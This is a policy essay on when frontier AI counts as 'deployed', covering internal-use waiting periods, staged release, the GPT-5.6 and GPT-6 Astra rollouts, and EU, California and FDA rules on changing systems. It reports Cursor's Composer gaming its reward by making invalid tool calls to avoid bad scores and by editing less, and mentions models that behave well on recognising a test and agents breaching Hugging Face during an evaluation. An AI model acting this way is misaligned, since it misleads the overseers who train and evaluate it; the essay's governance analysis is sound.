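The large developers' voluntary policies mostly regulate internal use according to what a model can do. Pistillo describes thresholds for AI research in the 2025 policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works only remotely. Google DeepMind had one threshold for substantially accelerating AI progress and another for automating the work of any of its teams that improve AI capabilities.

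Developers' policies set different consequences for reaching a capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers significant agents that the company deploys only internally, if they substantially advance what its systems can do. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for a safety review before large-scale internal deployment of a model that has reached the framework's research thresholds. Below those levels, neither policy makes the start of internal use a formal event like a product launch.

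Anthropic's practice has changed fastest. A plan on its alignment blog starts post-deployment monitoring when the company rolls a system out "both for internal R&D and external use", treating the two as one stage. The 24-hour review of the early Mythos Preview added a separate check before internal use. A day is enough to find out whether a model does something obviously destructive when it has access to a company's servers, but it is very little time to detect a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test.

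In late 2026, Anthropic delayed the "full internal deployment" of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company also began to require closely restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models.

### A fixed period before internal use

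In November 2026, Anna Wang proposed a fixed testing period before internal use begins. Testers would have time to test the model before anyone, including product teams, depended on it for work. The rule would also replace a vague transition with two dates, the end of training and the first permitted use.

The obvious difficulty with testing before internal use is how long it takes. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU code of practice as treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release and spent about three of them on active evaluation. Both figures concern testing before release, when staff may already be using the model. If Anthropic had waited 20 business days from 24 February before using Mythos Preview internally,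 its staff would have got the early version on 24 March, two weeks before the public announcement.

It is hard to decide when the waiting period should start. Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview when it prepared to give staff an early version. If the period starts when training ends, a company can use checkpoints for weeks beforehand. If every checkpoint has its own waiting period, a developer that saves a new checkpoint each day may never be able to use a current version. A workable rule would probably start a waiting period for the first checkpoint that is much more capable than anything already in use, and exempt small improvements.

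Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a narrower wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors without human involvement. A developer would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible authority could extend that period. Mynavi News reports that he also wants risk assessments to be mandatory when internal use starts, and authorities to be able to block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.

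Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those two weeks, it will not use a new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it may use the model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The kind of testing period Wang proposes would instead come before any internal use.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants AI companies to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude models. Six 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks, a trivial delay to someone who expects a catastrophe. Two weeks is still a real improvement on 24 hours for human researchers who need to examine a new model before it starts shaping the next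 one, though it is only half of what the EU code suggests for most evaluations.

A fixed waiting period also sets no test that the model has to pass. If testers find a serious fault on the thirteenth day, the rule still lets the company proceed as planned on the fifteenth. Amodei's proposed power to block internal use would solve this problem, but the voluntary pledge has no equivalent that anyone outside Anthropic could enforce.

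### Objections to counting internal use

Testing and use overlap. Developers learn how a model behaves by giving it realistic jobs, and an employee who tries a new model on her actual work is both testing and using it. The Hugging Face break-in makes it even harder to define deployment as first real use, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. A model can affect another company's systems while its developer says it is only testing the model.

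One answer is to look at what happens to the output. If the company keeps the model's repair to the billing software, it has used the model, whatever the engineer intended. Access is an even simpler marker, and Anthropic gave the exact date its staff got Mythos Preview. Neither answer covers the Hugging Face case, which needs safety rules for testing. A government could write those rules without deciding that testing is deployment.

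Companies also have reasons for keeping internal models secret. If a company announced that its staff had started using a much stronger model, competitors would learn how far it had got and thieves would learn when to try to steal the model. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend giving selected government agencies and cleared staff a system card before internal deployment, and SB 53's confidential summaries have a similar rationale. This protects the secret fairly well but defeats much of the transparency report's purpose, since customers and independent researchers learn nothing.

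The objection that matters most to developers is probably that waiting would slow their research. WPXI reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days that applied to only one company could erase most of its lead. That is a reason to impose the same wait on every developer, as Amodei asks legislators to do. Exempting safety research would reduce the burden further, but it would require enforcing a line between safety research and other work. Better tools for finding flaws in a model's reasoning, for example, can help a company make the model both safer and more capable.

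First supply is clearly easier to verify than first use, because a customer can prove that she has access to a model, but an outsider cannot see an employee using one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic already writes one framework for SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy.

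The usual response is to give outsiders access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators access like an employee's, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that invited researchers can learn things about internal use that a company would not put in a press release. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Employees are another source of information, and SB 53 protects some of those who report dangers. California still relies largely on the developer's word for the quarterly summaries, because the law does not require an outside audit of them.

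## Deployment as a series of widening access decisions

In this section, "deployment" means a series of decisions, each of which lets more people use a model or lets the same people do more with it. The official who keeps the register would add an entry each time a developer widened access, and the entries together would record the deployment.

This view is attractive because a preview for twenty companies and a launch to millions of people carry very different risks, though only the preview counts as first supply. If each widening is a separate decision, a developer can justify the preview on modest evidence and gather stronger evidence before the launch. However, it is hard to say which of the many small changes in access count as decisions.

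### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text fluently. It trained four versions, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and released them from smallest to largest in February, May, August and November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger versions tended to write more coherently, and OpenAI feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

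OpenAI used the nine months to study how people used the smaller versions before deciding whether to release the larger ones. It watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but little sign that anyone could. It also wanted to give researchers time to prepare. In May it published samples from all four versions, so anyone could study the largest model's output six months before they could download it.

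Four universities and research institutes worked with OpenAI on misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. OpenAI gave partners the model for research under a non-commercial agreement, access to the larger versions through a secure interface, or both. Some outsiders could therefore use versions that the public could not.

GPT-2 is a weaker precedent for the graded view than its fame suggests, because at each public stage OpenAI released a different model to everyone at once, as a download it could not take back. The first-supply definition is easy to apply here, since each of the four models had its own release date. It is harder to apply when a developer keeps one model on its own servers and gradually widens access to it, as the largest companies now usually do.

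### Solaiman's gradient

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways developers released systems between 2018 and 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer cut off access? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher | No outside access to cut off |
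| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as time passes | GPT-2 | Depends on what it has released so far |
| Hosted | Use the model through an interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes adapt it | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | Run the model on their own machines, without getting every component | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
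| Fully open | Download everything, including the training data | BLOOM | No |

More open releases let outside researchers examine a system more thoroughly, but they give the developer less control over what people do with it. Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who may have access, as a further decision. A developer can gate a chatbot, an API or a download, although people who receive a download can pass it on.

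The second level, staged release, does not really belong on the scale because it is a way of moving between levels over time. Solaiman lists GPT-2 as staged because of how it was first released, but notes that it might count as downloadable today.

A single scale also cannot rank every pair of releases. Suppose one developer sends its model's weights to ten universities and another opens a chatbot to everyone. The first release ranks as more open because the universities can download the model, but the second reaches far more people. Which deployment is wider depends on whether the concern is losing control of the model or the number of people using it.

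### What a developer can widen separately

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Beyond Release* (2025) that an AI system's effects depend on much more than what its developer has released. People also need the money and hardware to run a model, the technical means to operate it, and a version that is useful to them, for example in their own language. Meta lets anyone download Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least eight specialised chips costing about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. If another company offers the model cheaply through a website, many more people can use it, even though Meta has released nothing new.

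A developer that hosts a model on its own servers has at least five decisions to make, and it can change most of them independently.

The most familiar decision is who has access. A developer can add customers one at a time, open access to a whole country, or let in anyone who accepts the terms. It can separately decide which capabilities to switch on. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that members of Daybreak Blue could use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, while Daybreak Red offered a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for checking that attacks on software flaws work. The public could already use Sol by then, so Daybreak Blue lifted restrictions for approved defenders on a model that was already widely available.

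A developer can also cap the number of requests an account may send. Caps matter most for abuse that needs volume, such as spam or searching thousands of websites for weaknesses. Sometimes a developer limits access because it lacks capacity. OpenAI planned a much faster version of Sol for July 2026 and offered it only to select customers until it had more hardware.

Tools can make a larger difference than any of these. A model that only writes text can suggest a command, but a person has to run it. Once the developer connects the same model to a browser or a company's servers, it can run the command itself. A mistake can then do direct damage, even though the audience and the weights are unchanged.

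The last decision is whether to keep the power to revoke access. A developer with an API can block a user at any time, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, but it cannot even monitor someone who runs downloaded weights at home. The developer can reverse the other four decisions but cannot undo the publication of weights, so publication deserves the strictest test.

### The categories of the Partnership on AI and Meta

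The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil-society groups. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends different practices for different combinations of model and release. A developer first picks one of three model types, based on the model's capability, and then one of four release types. "Closed development" covers models that only staff and a few outside testers can use. "Research release" is for demonstrating an idea rather than supplying a finished product. "Restricted API and hosted access" keeps the model on controlled servers, and "open access" releases at least the weights. A developer that releases a model in phases should choose its current stage and return to the guidance as its plans progress.

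Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, lists five types of deployment. Internal deployment gives only Meta's personnel access to the model. Limited deployment gives a final version to vetted outsiders. Controlled deployment gives it to a small percentage of a product's users, as in an A/B test. A closed release makes the model widely available in Meta's products, and an open release publishes its weights.

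Meta's categories separate vetted partners from ordinary users in a small trial, while the Partnership's do not. Vetted partners know that they have an unreleased model and have usually agreed to terms for it. People in a 1% trial of a messaging app may not know that they are in a trial. If the app has a billion users, the trial includes ten million people, so "controlled" deployment can reach far more people than "limited" deployment.

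The Partnership's scheme has no obvious place for a model that employees use for everyday work, because its closed development category is about testing. It is also unclear where the scheme would put a programme such as the Mythos Preview partnership, whose partners were few and chosen, as in closed development, but did real work on a hosted model, as in restricted access. Meta's limited deployment category fits that programme well. But Meta defines a closed release by its own products and, unlike the Partnership, does not explicitly cover a public API for other companies' software.

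Both schemes include checks at some changes of stage. Before a controlled deployment that is likely to be more capable than earlier ones in a dangerous area, Meta makes a preliminary assessment. If the assessment shows materially higher risk than Meta had thought, Meta must add safeguards before going ahead. It publishes a full report at closed or open release, including what it learned from earlier stages. It updates the report if it later gives the model more "affordances", for instance by publishing weights it had kept closed. The Partnership recommends renewed checks after a major update, such as connecting a model to live databases.

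### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in steps in the summer of 2026, and the US government helped decide who got access first. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. The scheme was not yet in place when GPT-5.6 was ready. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

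The preview began on 26 June, with roughly 20 partners according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it had only informed officials. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that chief executive Sam Altman had put it more strongly in a memo to staff, saying that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also reportedly phoned Altman to warn against going ahead without the agreement of more agencies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe the process as OpenAI sharing names and the government giving feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but a customer without government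 approval could not get the model.

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. Twenty trusted partners could show whether the safeguards got in the way of honest work, but they could reveal little about misuse because they had no reason to attack the safeguards. OpenAI had outside experts continue those attacks during the preview. It published a system card with the preview but held a larger set of test results for the general launch.

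Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman later called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. On 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the government had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI announced the launch and began extending the preview worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The public got the models on 9 July, thirteen days after the first partners.

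Under the first-supply definition, OpenAI deployed GPT-5.6 by 26 June. The graded view also includes the worldwide extension of the preview and the public launch. Those later stages matter here because the government cleared twenty customers in June and everyone else only in July.

### GPT-6 Astra and its cyber functions

With its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI widened the audience much faster than the capabilities. It had slowed the release in August to add safety tests, and it later classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. (OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of it, because Sol found flaws in two browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack.)

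OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in Daybreak would get access first, followed "in the coming days" by customers on ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and developers using the API. Some users were annoyed at having to wait, and Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

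The cyber functions had a separate schedule. OpenAI said it would give a group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work first, and Daybreak Blue members later. Fortune (2026) reported that approved Daybreak customers could meanwhile use Astra for common defensive tasks. The launch version allowed secure code review, for example, but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

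The question of when OpenAI deployed Astra therefore has several reasonable answers. Subscribers could soon use the model to write software, while many professional defenders were still waiting for the functions they most wanted. A register that listed a single deployment date for Astra would probably give early September, when only testers had access to the most dangerous part of the system.

This arrangement depends on the safeguards, because every subscriber's requests go to a model that OpenAI considers capable of serious attacks, and only training and filters stop it from helping subscribers with them. If someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards, the advanced functions have in effect reached the public without anyone at OpenAI deciding to widen access. The US government had this worry about Fable 5 when it cut off access in June.

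### Whether a scale can be enforced

Lawyers and regulators have good reason to dislike a definition with no single trigger. To fine a company for missing a duty, an authority has to show when the duty began. Developers add customers and adjust limits all the time. If every such change counts as deployment, companies will constantly file reports that go unread. If only "significant" widening counts, a developer can widen access in steps too small to qualify. Using first supply as the trigger avoids both problems because it happens only once.

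The GPT-5.6 preview shows another risk. Each stage had a clear barrier, but nobody had published what a customer or a model needed to pass it. Because there was no rule, a rejected customer could not have shown that officials had applied one wrongly. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that a system without criteria or appeals lets the government favour some companies over others, and the former Trump adviser Dean Ball called it an "informal" licensing regime. OpenAI itself said it did not want the process to become the long-term default.

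The best reply is to give each stage its own entry test, published in advance, so that an authority can enforce several separate triggers instead of one. Part of Meta's framework already works like this. For internal deployment, Meta tests the hacking ability of the base model. For apps and APIs, it adds tools that an attacker might use, and for open weights it also retrains the model to bring out more of its ability. Meta provisionally rates the model "high" risk if it succeeds on at least 75% of the simple exercises in any category, with ten attempts at each. Meta will not then go ahead with that deployment before running harder tests.

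But Meta sets those tests and can change them. In its April 2026 revision, it changed the consequence of a "high" rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and that of a "critical" rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change may be reasonable, since good safeguards might make a dangerous model safe enough to release. Still, a company about to fail its own test can revise it, so the tests would be binding only if someone else set them.

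*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Outside auditors would then be less afraid of losing access for publishing unflattering results, and the early users would probably be more varied than a group of customers favoured by the developer. Such a board could also have handled the GPT-5.6 list, with published criteria and an appeals process.

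### An illustrative set of entry tests

The tests below are illustrative. No law or company uses them, and the numbers are only there to make the example concrete. Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws.

| Before the developer allows | It must show that |
| --- | --- |
| Internal use | The model leaves monitoring switched on during 500 realistic tasks in a copy of the company's network, and staff can shut it down within five minutes |
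| Access for 20 partners | Every partner meets published criteria, and the developer can cut off any partner within an hour |
| General availability with advanced cyber functions off | Hired attackers with ordinary accounts fail to get a working exploit in two weeks, and the filters block fewer than 2% of harmless coding requests |
| Advanced cyber functions for approved defenders | Each defender has proved their identity and has permission to test the systems concerned |
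| Open weights | Even after specialists have removed the safeguards, the model helps attackers no more than models already available for download |

Another rule prevents the developer from avoiding a test by expanding access slowly. The developer must repeat the test for its current step whenever the total number of requests it allows reaches ten times the level at the last test. Suppose that at the last test the 20 partners could each send 1,000 requests a day, or 20,000 altogether. The developer then doubles the number of partners to 40, and a month later raises the allowance to 5,000 requests each. Neither change is a tenfold increase, but the total is now 200,000 a day, so the developer has to repeat the partner test. Smaller changes go into a log and need no approval.

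If the developer passed the third test but failed the fourth, it would launch to the public and withhold the advanced functions. OpenAI did roughly the same with Astra, but here an outsider could see which requirement was still unmet. If the developer failed the fifth test, it could keep selling access to the model indefinitely without publishing the weights.

An inspector would need the right to examine the developer's records to enforce the steps for internal use and selected partners, and the rule on total requests. The 500 tasks and the two weeks are guesses about how much evidence is enough, and a regulator would have to revise them as models improved. All five tests also depend on the model staying the same from one test to the next.

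## Deployment of a system that keeps changing after release

Most AI systems change soon after release. Fable 5 came back on 1 July 2026 with a new classifier, and Anthropic later loosened its biology safeguards, but the product name stayed the same. Some people conclude that users are soon using a different system from the one the developer launched. On this view, "deployment" means putting a particular version of a system into use, so a large enough change is a new deployment. The official who keeps the register would add an entry for each one.

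The main argument for this view is that test results apply only to the version tested. If a developer publishes a system card in June and retrains the model in August, its customers are relying on results for a system they no longer have. Even a routine update can change behaviour considerably. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, made the model flatter its users. It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to count.

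### How a released system changes

| Change | What happens | Does it alter the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | The developer trains the model further and replaces the old version | Yes |
| Training on live feedback | The developer retrains on how users respond to the model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | The customer trains its own variant on its own examples | Yes, in that variant only |
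| Stored memory | The system keeps notes on a user and shows them to the model later | No |
| New tools | The developer or customer connects the model to other software | No |
| New instructions or filters | Someone rewrites the standing text the model reads first, or the checks around it | No |

"Continued learning" means change that comes from use, either through retraining on user data or through stored memory. Stored memory does not change the model's weights. The system adds saved notes to the text the model reads at the start of a conversation, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers from the same weights.

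Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, argues that a system's behaviour depends on six things together: its code, data, data processing, weights, prompts and environment. A version number that tracks only the weights would therefore miss changes to the other five. Alenezi adds that a system can get worse even when none of its parts has changed, because the world has changed. For example, a coding assistant may keep recommending a command that programmers stopped using last year. Rules about modifications would not catch this, so even an unchanged system needs periodic retesting.

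### Cursor's models

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has retrained models several times a day on data from live use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

A simplified scoring rule shows how the training works. The model gets 0.75 points for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

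This method needs data from the version that Cursor is currently training, so after each adjustment Cursor has to release the new version to users and record which suggestions they accept. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions.

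Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from people using the current checkpoint and turns users' reactions into scores. It then adjusts all the weights and releases the new version if tests show no significant loss of ability.

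Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself. It did not publish error margins or say how many cycles the gains took.

The training also produced two unwanted behaviors in Composer. Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and changed the scoring.

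Nobody at Cursor had decided that Composer should edit less, so a rule requiring companies to report planned changes would not have covered this one. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one might have seen little difference. For systems like these, release is a step in training, so a definition that places deployment after training gives it no obvious starting point.

However, a register entry for every version would be useless, because at one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 1,750 a year. Testing would not catch every bad version. If one new version in ten were worse than the last and the tests wrongly passed 1% of those, about two bad versions a year would reach users, though Cursor might replace each within hours.

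### Four rules for deciding when a change counts

The European Commission rejects the idea that a developer deploys its own model again each time it changes it. Under the Commission's rule, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is a single model, including changes made after release and work that others do on the provider's behalf. The Commission chose this rule because developers compress models, merge them and train new ones on their outputs, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

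Updating a model therefore does not place it on the market a second time, but the provider still has duties. It must keep the documentation current and assess systemic risk throughout the model's life, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. It must also keep counting the computation it uses. If a provider trains a model with 9×10²⁴ operations and later adds 2×10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵ and the provider has to notify the Commission.

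This rule avoids arguments about which updates matter, and a provider gains nothing by calling a large change minor. But outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is assessing risk "continuously", though they can easily see when it has missed a deadline.

The Commission has a different rule for outsiders who modify a model. An outsider becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than one third of the computation used to train the original. It argues that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the risks of such a large change. The new provider has to document only its own modification, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

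For a model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 10²⁵. If an outsider doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at one third of the general threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3×10²⁴, a third of the cutoff in this example. The Commission expects few modifications to reach either cutoff at present, and says in its published answers that most fine-tuning will fall below the cutoff.

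The Commission treats the same change to a model differently depending on who makes it. Cursor's Composer 2.5, for example, is based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If Cursor retrains Composer 2.5 on live use, the one-third test applies to Cursor, but if Moonshot did the same training, the Commission would still consider the result the same model.

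A third rule in the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), such a change requires a new conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before going on the market.

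The same article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider had decided on them by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might write "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" and claim that it covers nearly any change.

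Nobody has much experience with this rule yet. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers have postponed compliance with the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, and that the Commission's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* says that a company may also take on the provider's duties if it modifies or rebrands someone else's high-risk system.

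California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model but doesn't define that phrase. Instead, a large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The developer must follow that explanation, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Two companies could therefore make the same change to a model and only one would have to publish a report. A smaller frontier developer also has to report substantial modifications, but it doesn't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test it uses.

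### Five changes of a tenth each

Suppose a software firm retrains the model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations five times, using 3×10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the original amount, in each round. The retraining uses 1.5×10²⁵ operations in total, which is half the original amount and above the 10²⁵ threshold.

Whether the firm has become a provider depends on how the Commission counts the rounds of training. If it judges each round separately, the firm stays far below the threshold. If it adds them up, the total after three rounds is 9×10²⁴ operations, and the firm crosses the threshold in the fourth. The Commission could also compare each round with all the training the model has had so far, in which case the threshold rises with every round. By the fifth round the model has had 4.2×10²⁵ operations, and a third of that is 1.4×10²⁵.

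The guidelines refer to the computation used for "the modification" and have no rule for adding up the computation from several modifications. The case for adding it up is fairly strong, because the Commission chose the threshold expecting a change of that size to alter the model significantly, and splitting the training into rounds does little to prevent that. A firm that planned one large run and divided it to stay below the threshold would have a weak defence.

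The case is less clear if five firms each retrain the model once, using a tenth of the original training compute, and pass it on. None of them becomes a provider under the compute test. Yet the final model has had 50% more training compute than the original, and no firm has to document the combined result. If the original developer did all five rounds itself, the Commission would treat every version as the same model, and the developer would have to keep its risk assessment up to date.

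The other two rules do not count computation in this way, but small changes can add up under them too. A high-risk system could pass five successive reviews because each change was harmless on its own. The simplest remedy is to compare every new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that the number of steps a developer takes to reach a given result makes no difference.

### New tools with no new training

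Suppose the firm connects the model to a browser, staff email and the servers that run the firm's website, without changing the model's weights. The model can now run commands itself, but the firm has used no additional training computation.

The one-third test does not cover this change because, strictly, it applies to models, and the firm has changed only the system around the model. The test can also miss changes to the weights that use little compute. A short round of fine-tuning, for example, might remove a model's safeguards and raise its systemic risk considerably. Because the Commission calls the threshold indicative, it could still treat the firm that did the fine-tuning as a provider, but the firm could reasonably complain that it had relied on the published number.

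The AI Act's rule on substantial modification is better suited to new tools because it covers whole systems and depends on how their purpose and compliance have changed. If a recruitment system that previously ranked applications can now send rejections without a person checking them, the provider would have trouble arguing that nothing important had changed. But the rule covers only high-risk systems, so an ordinary coding assistant could gain control of a company's servers without triggering it.

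SB 53 is less clear about whether new tools require a new report. It requires a report for a modified "model", which seems to exclude tools. But the law defines an AI model as an engineered or machine-based "system" that varies in its level of autonomy, and a lawyer could argue that a model able to run its own commands is a substantially modified system under that definition. A developer that wanted to avoid this argument could list new tools in its framework as a reason for a new report.

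Computation is a reasonable first test for additional training because a company can calculate it before the training starts. A rule also needs a short list of changes that count however little computation they use, including giving a model tools to act on other people's systems and removing a major safeguard.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets makers of medical devices get approval for changes in advance. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can instead include a "predetermined change control plan" in its first application, describing the changes it expects to make. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

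FDA officials explained the three parts of a plan in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025):

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, and whether it will happen automatically and be the same everywhere. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and send out the update. It includes the results a new version must achieve.
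- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together. It compares the changed device with the device as it was before any of the changes.

The comparison in the third part addresses the problem of five small changes. A manufacturer cannot compare each update only with the one before it and ignore how far the device has moved from the version the FDA reviewed.

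The officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to work faster, as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version processes images 20% faster and is statistically as accurate as the original, so the manufacturer may release it and record the change in its own files. Later the manufacturer wants to use the software with a different dose of the accompanying imaging drug. The plan doesn't mention this, and the change could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

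A real example is Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scans, while version 2 also uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

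The plan required version 2 to meet the same accuracy targets as the original device. It also specified in advance that version 2 could be at most ten percentage points worse than version 1. Version 2 found 44.6% of the cases and version 1 found 41.0%, a difference of three patients. Version 2 was also slightly better at recognising patients without the disease. The improvements were too small to distinguish from chance, but the results ruled out a loss of ten points.

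Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, and ten points is a generous margin for software that initially found only 41% of cases. Still, the manufacturer had to say in advance how much worse a new version could be, which neither the one-third test nor SB 53 requires. The fixed accuracy targets also guard against a series of updates that each come within ten points of the previous version but together make the software much less accurate.

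These plans give manufacturers much less freedom than Cursor has. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing adaptive medical AI, notes that manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorisation and make only controlled changes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or for replacing the model at will. The FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them.

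### Whether re-approval would stop useful fixes

One objection to counting changes as new deployments is that developers would have to wait for approval before fixing anything. If a safeguard change like Fable 5's new classifier required a new assessment, users would have to keep the weaker safeguard or lose access until the assessment was complete. The EU code gives a figure of 20 business days for most evaluations, and Cursor could release more than 130 versions of Composer in that time.

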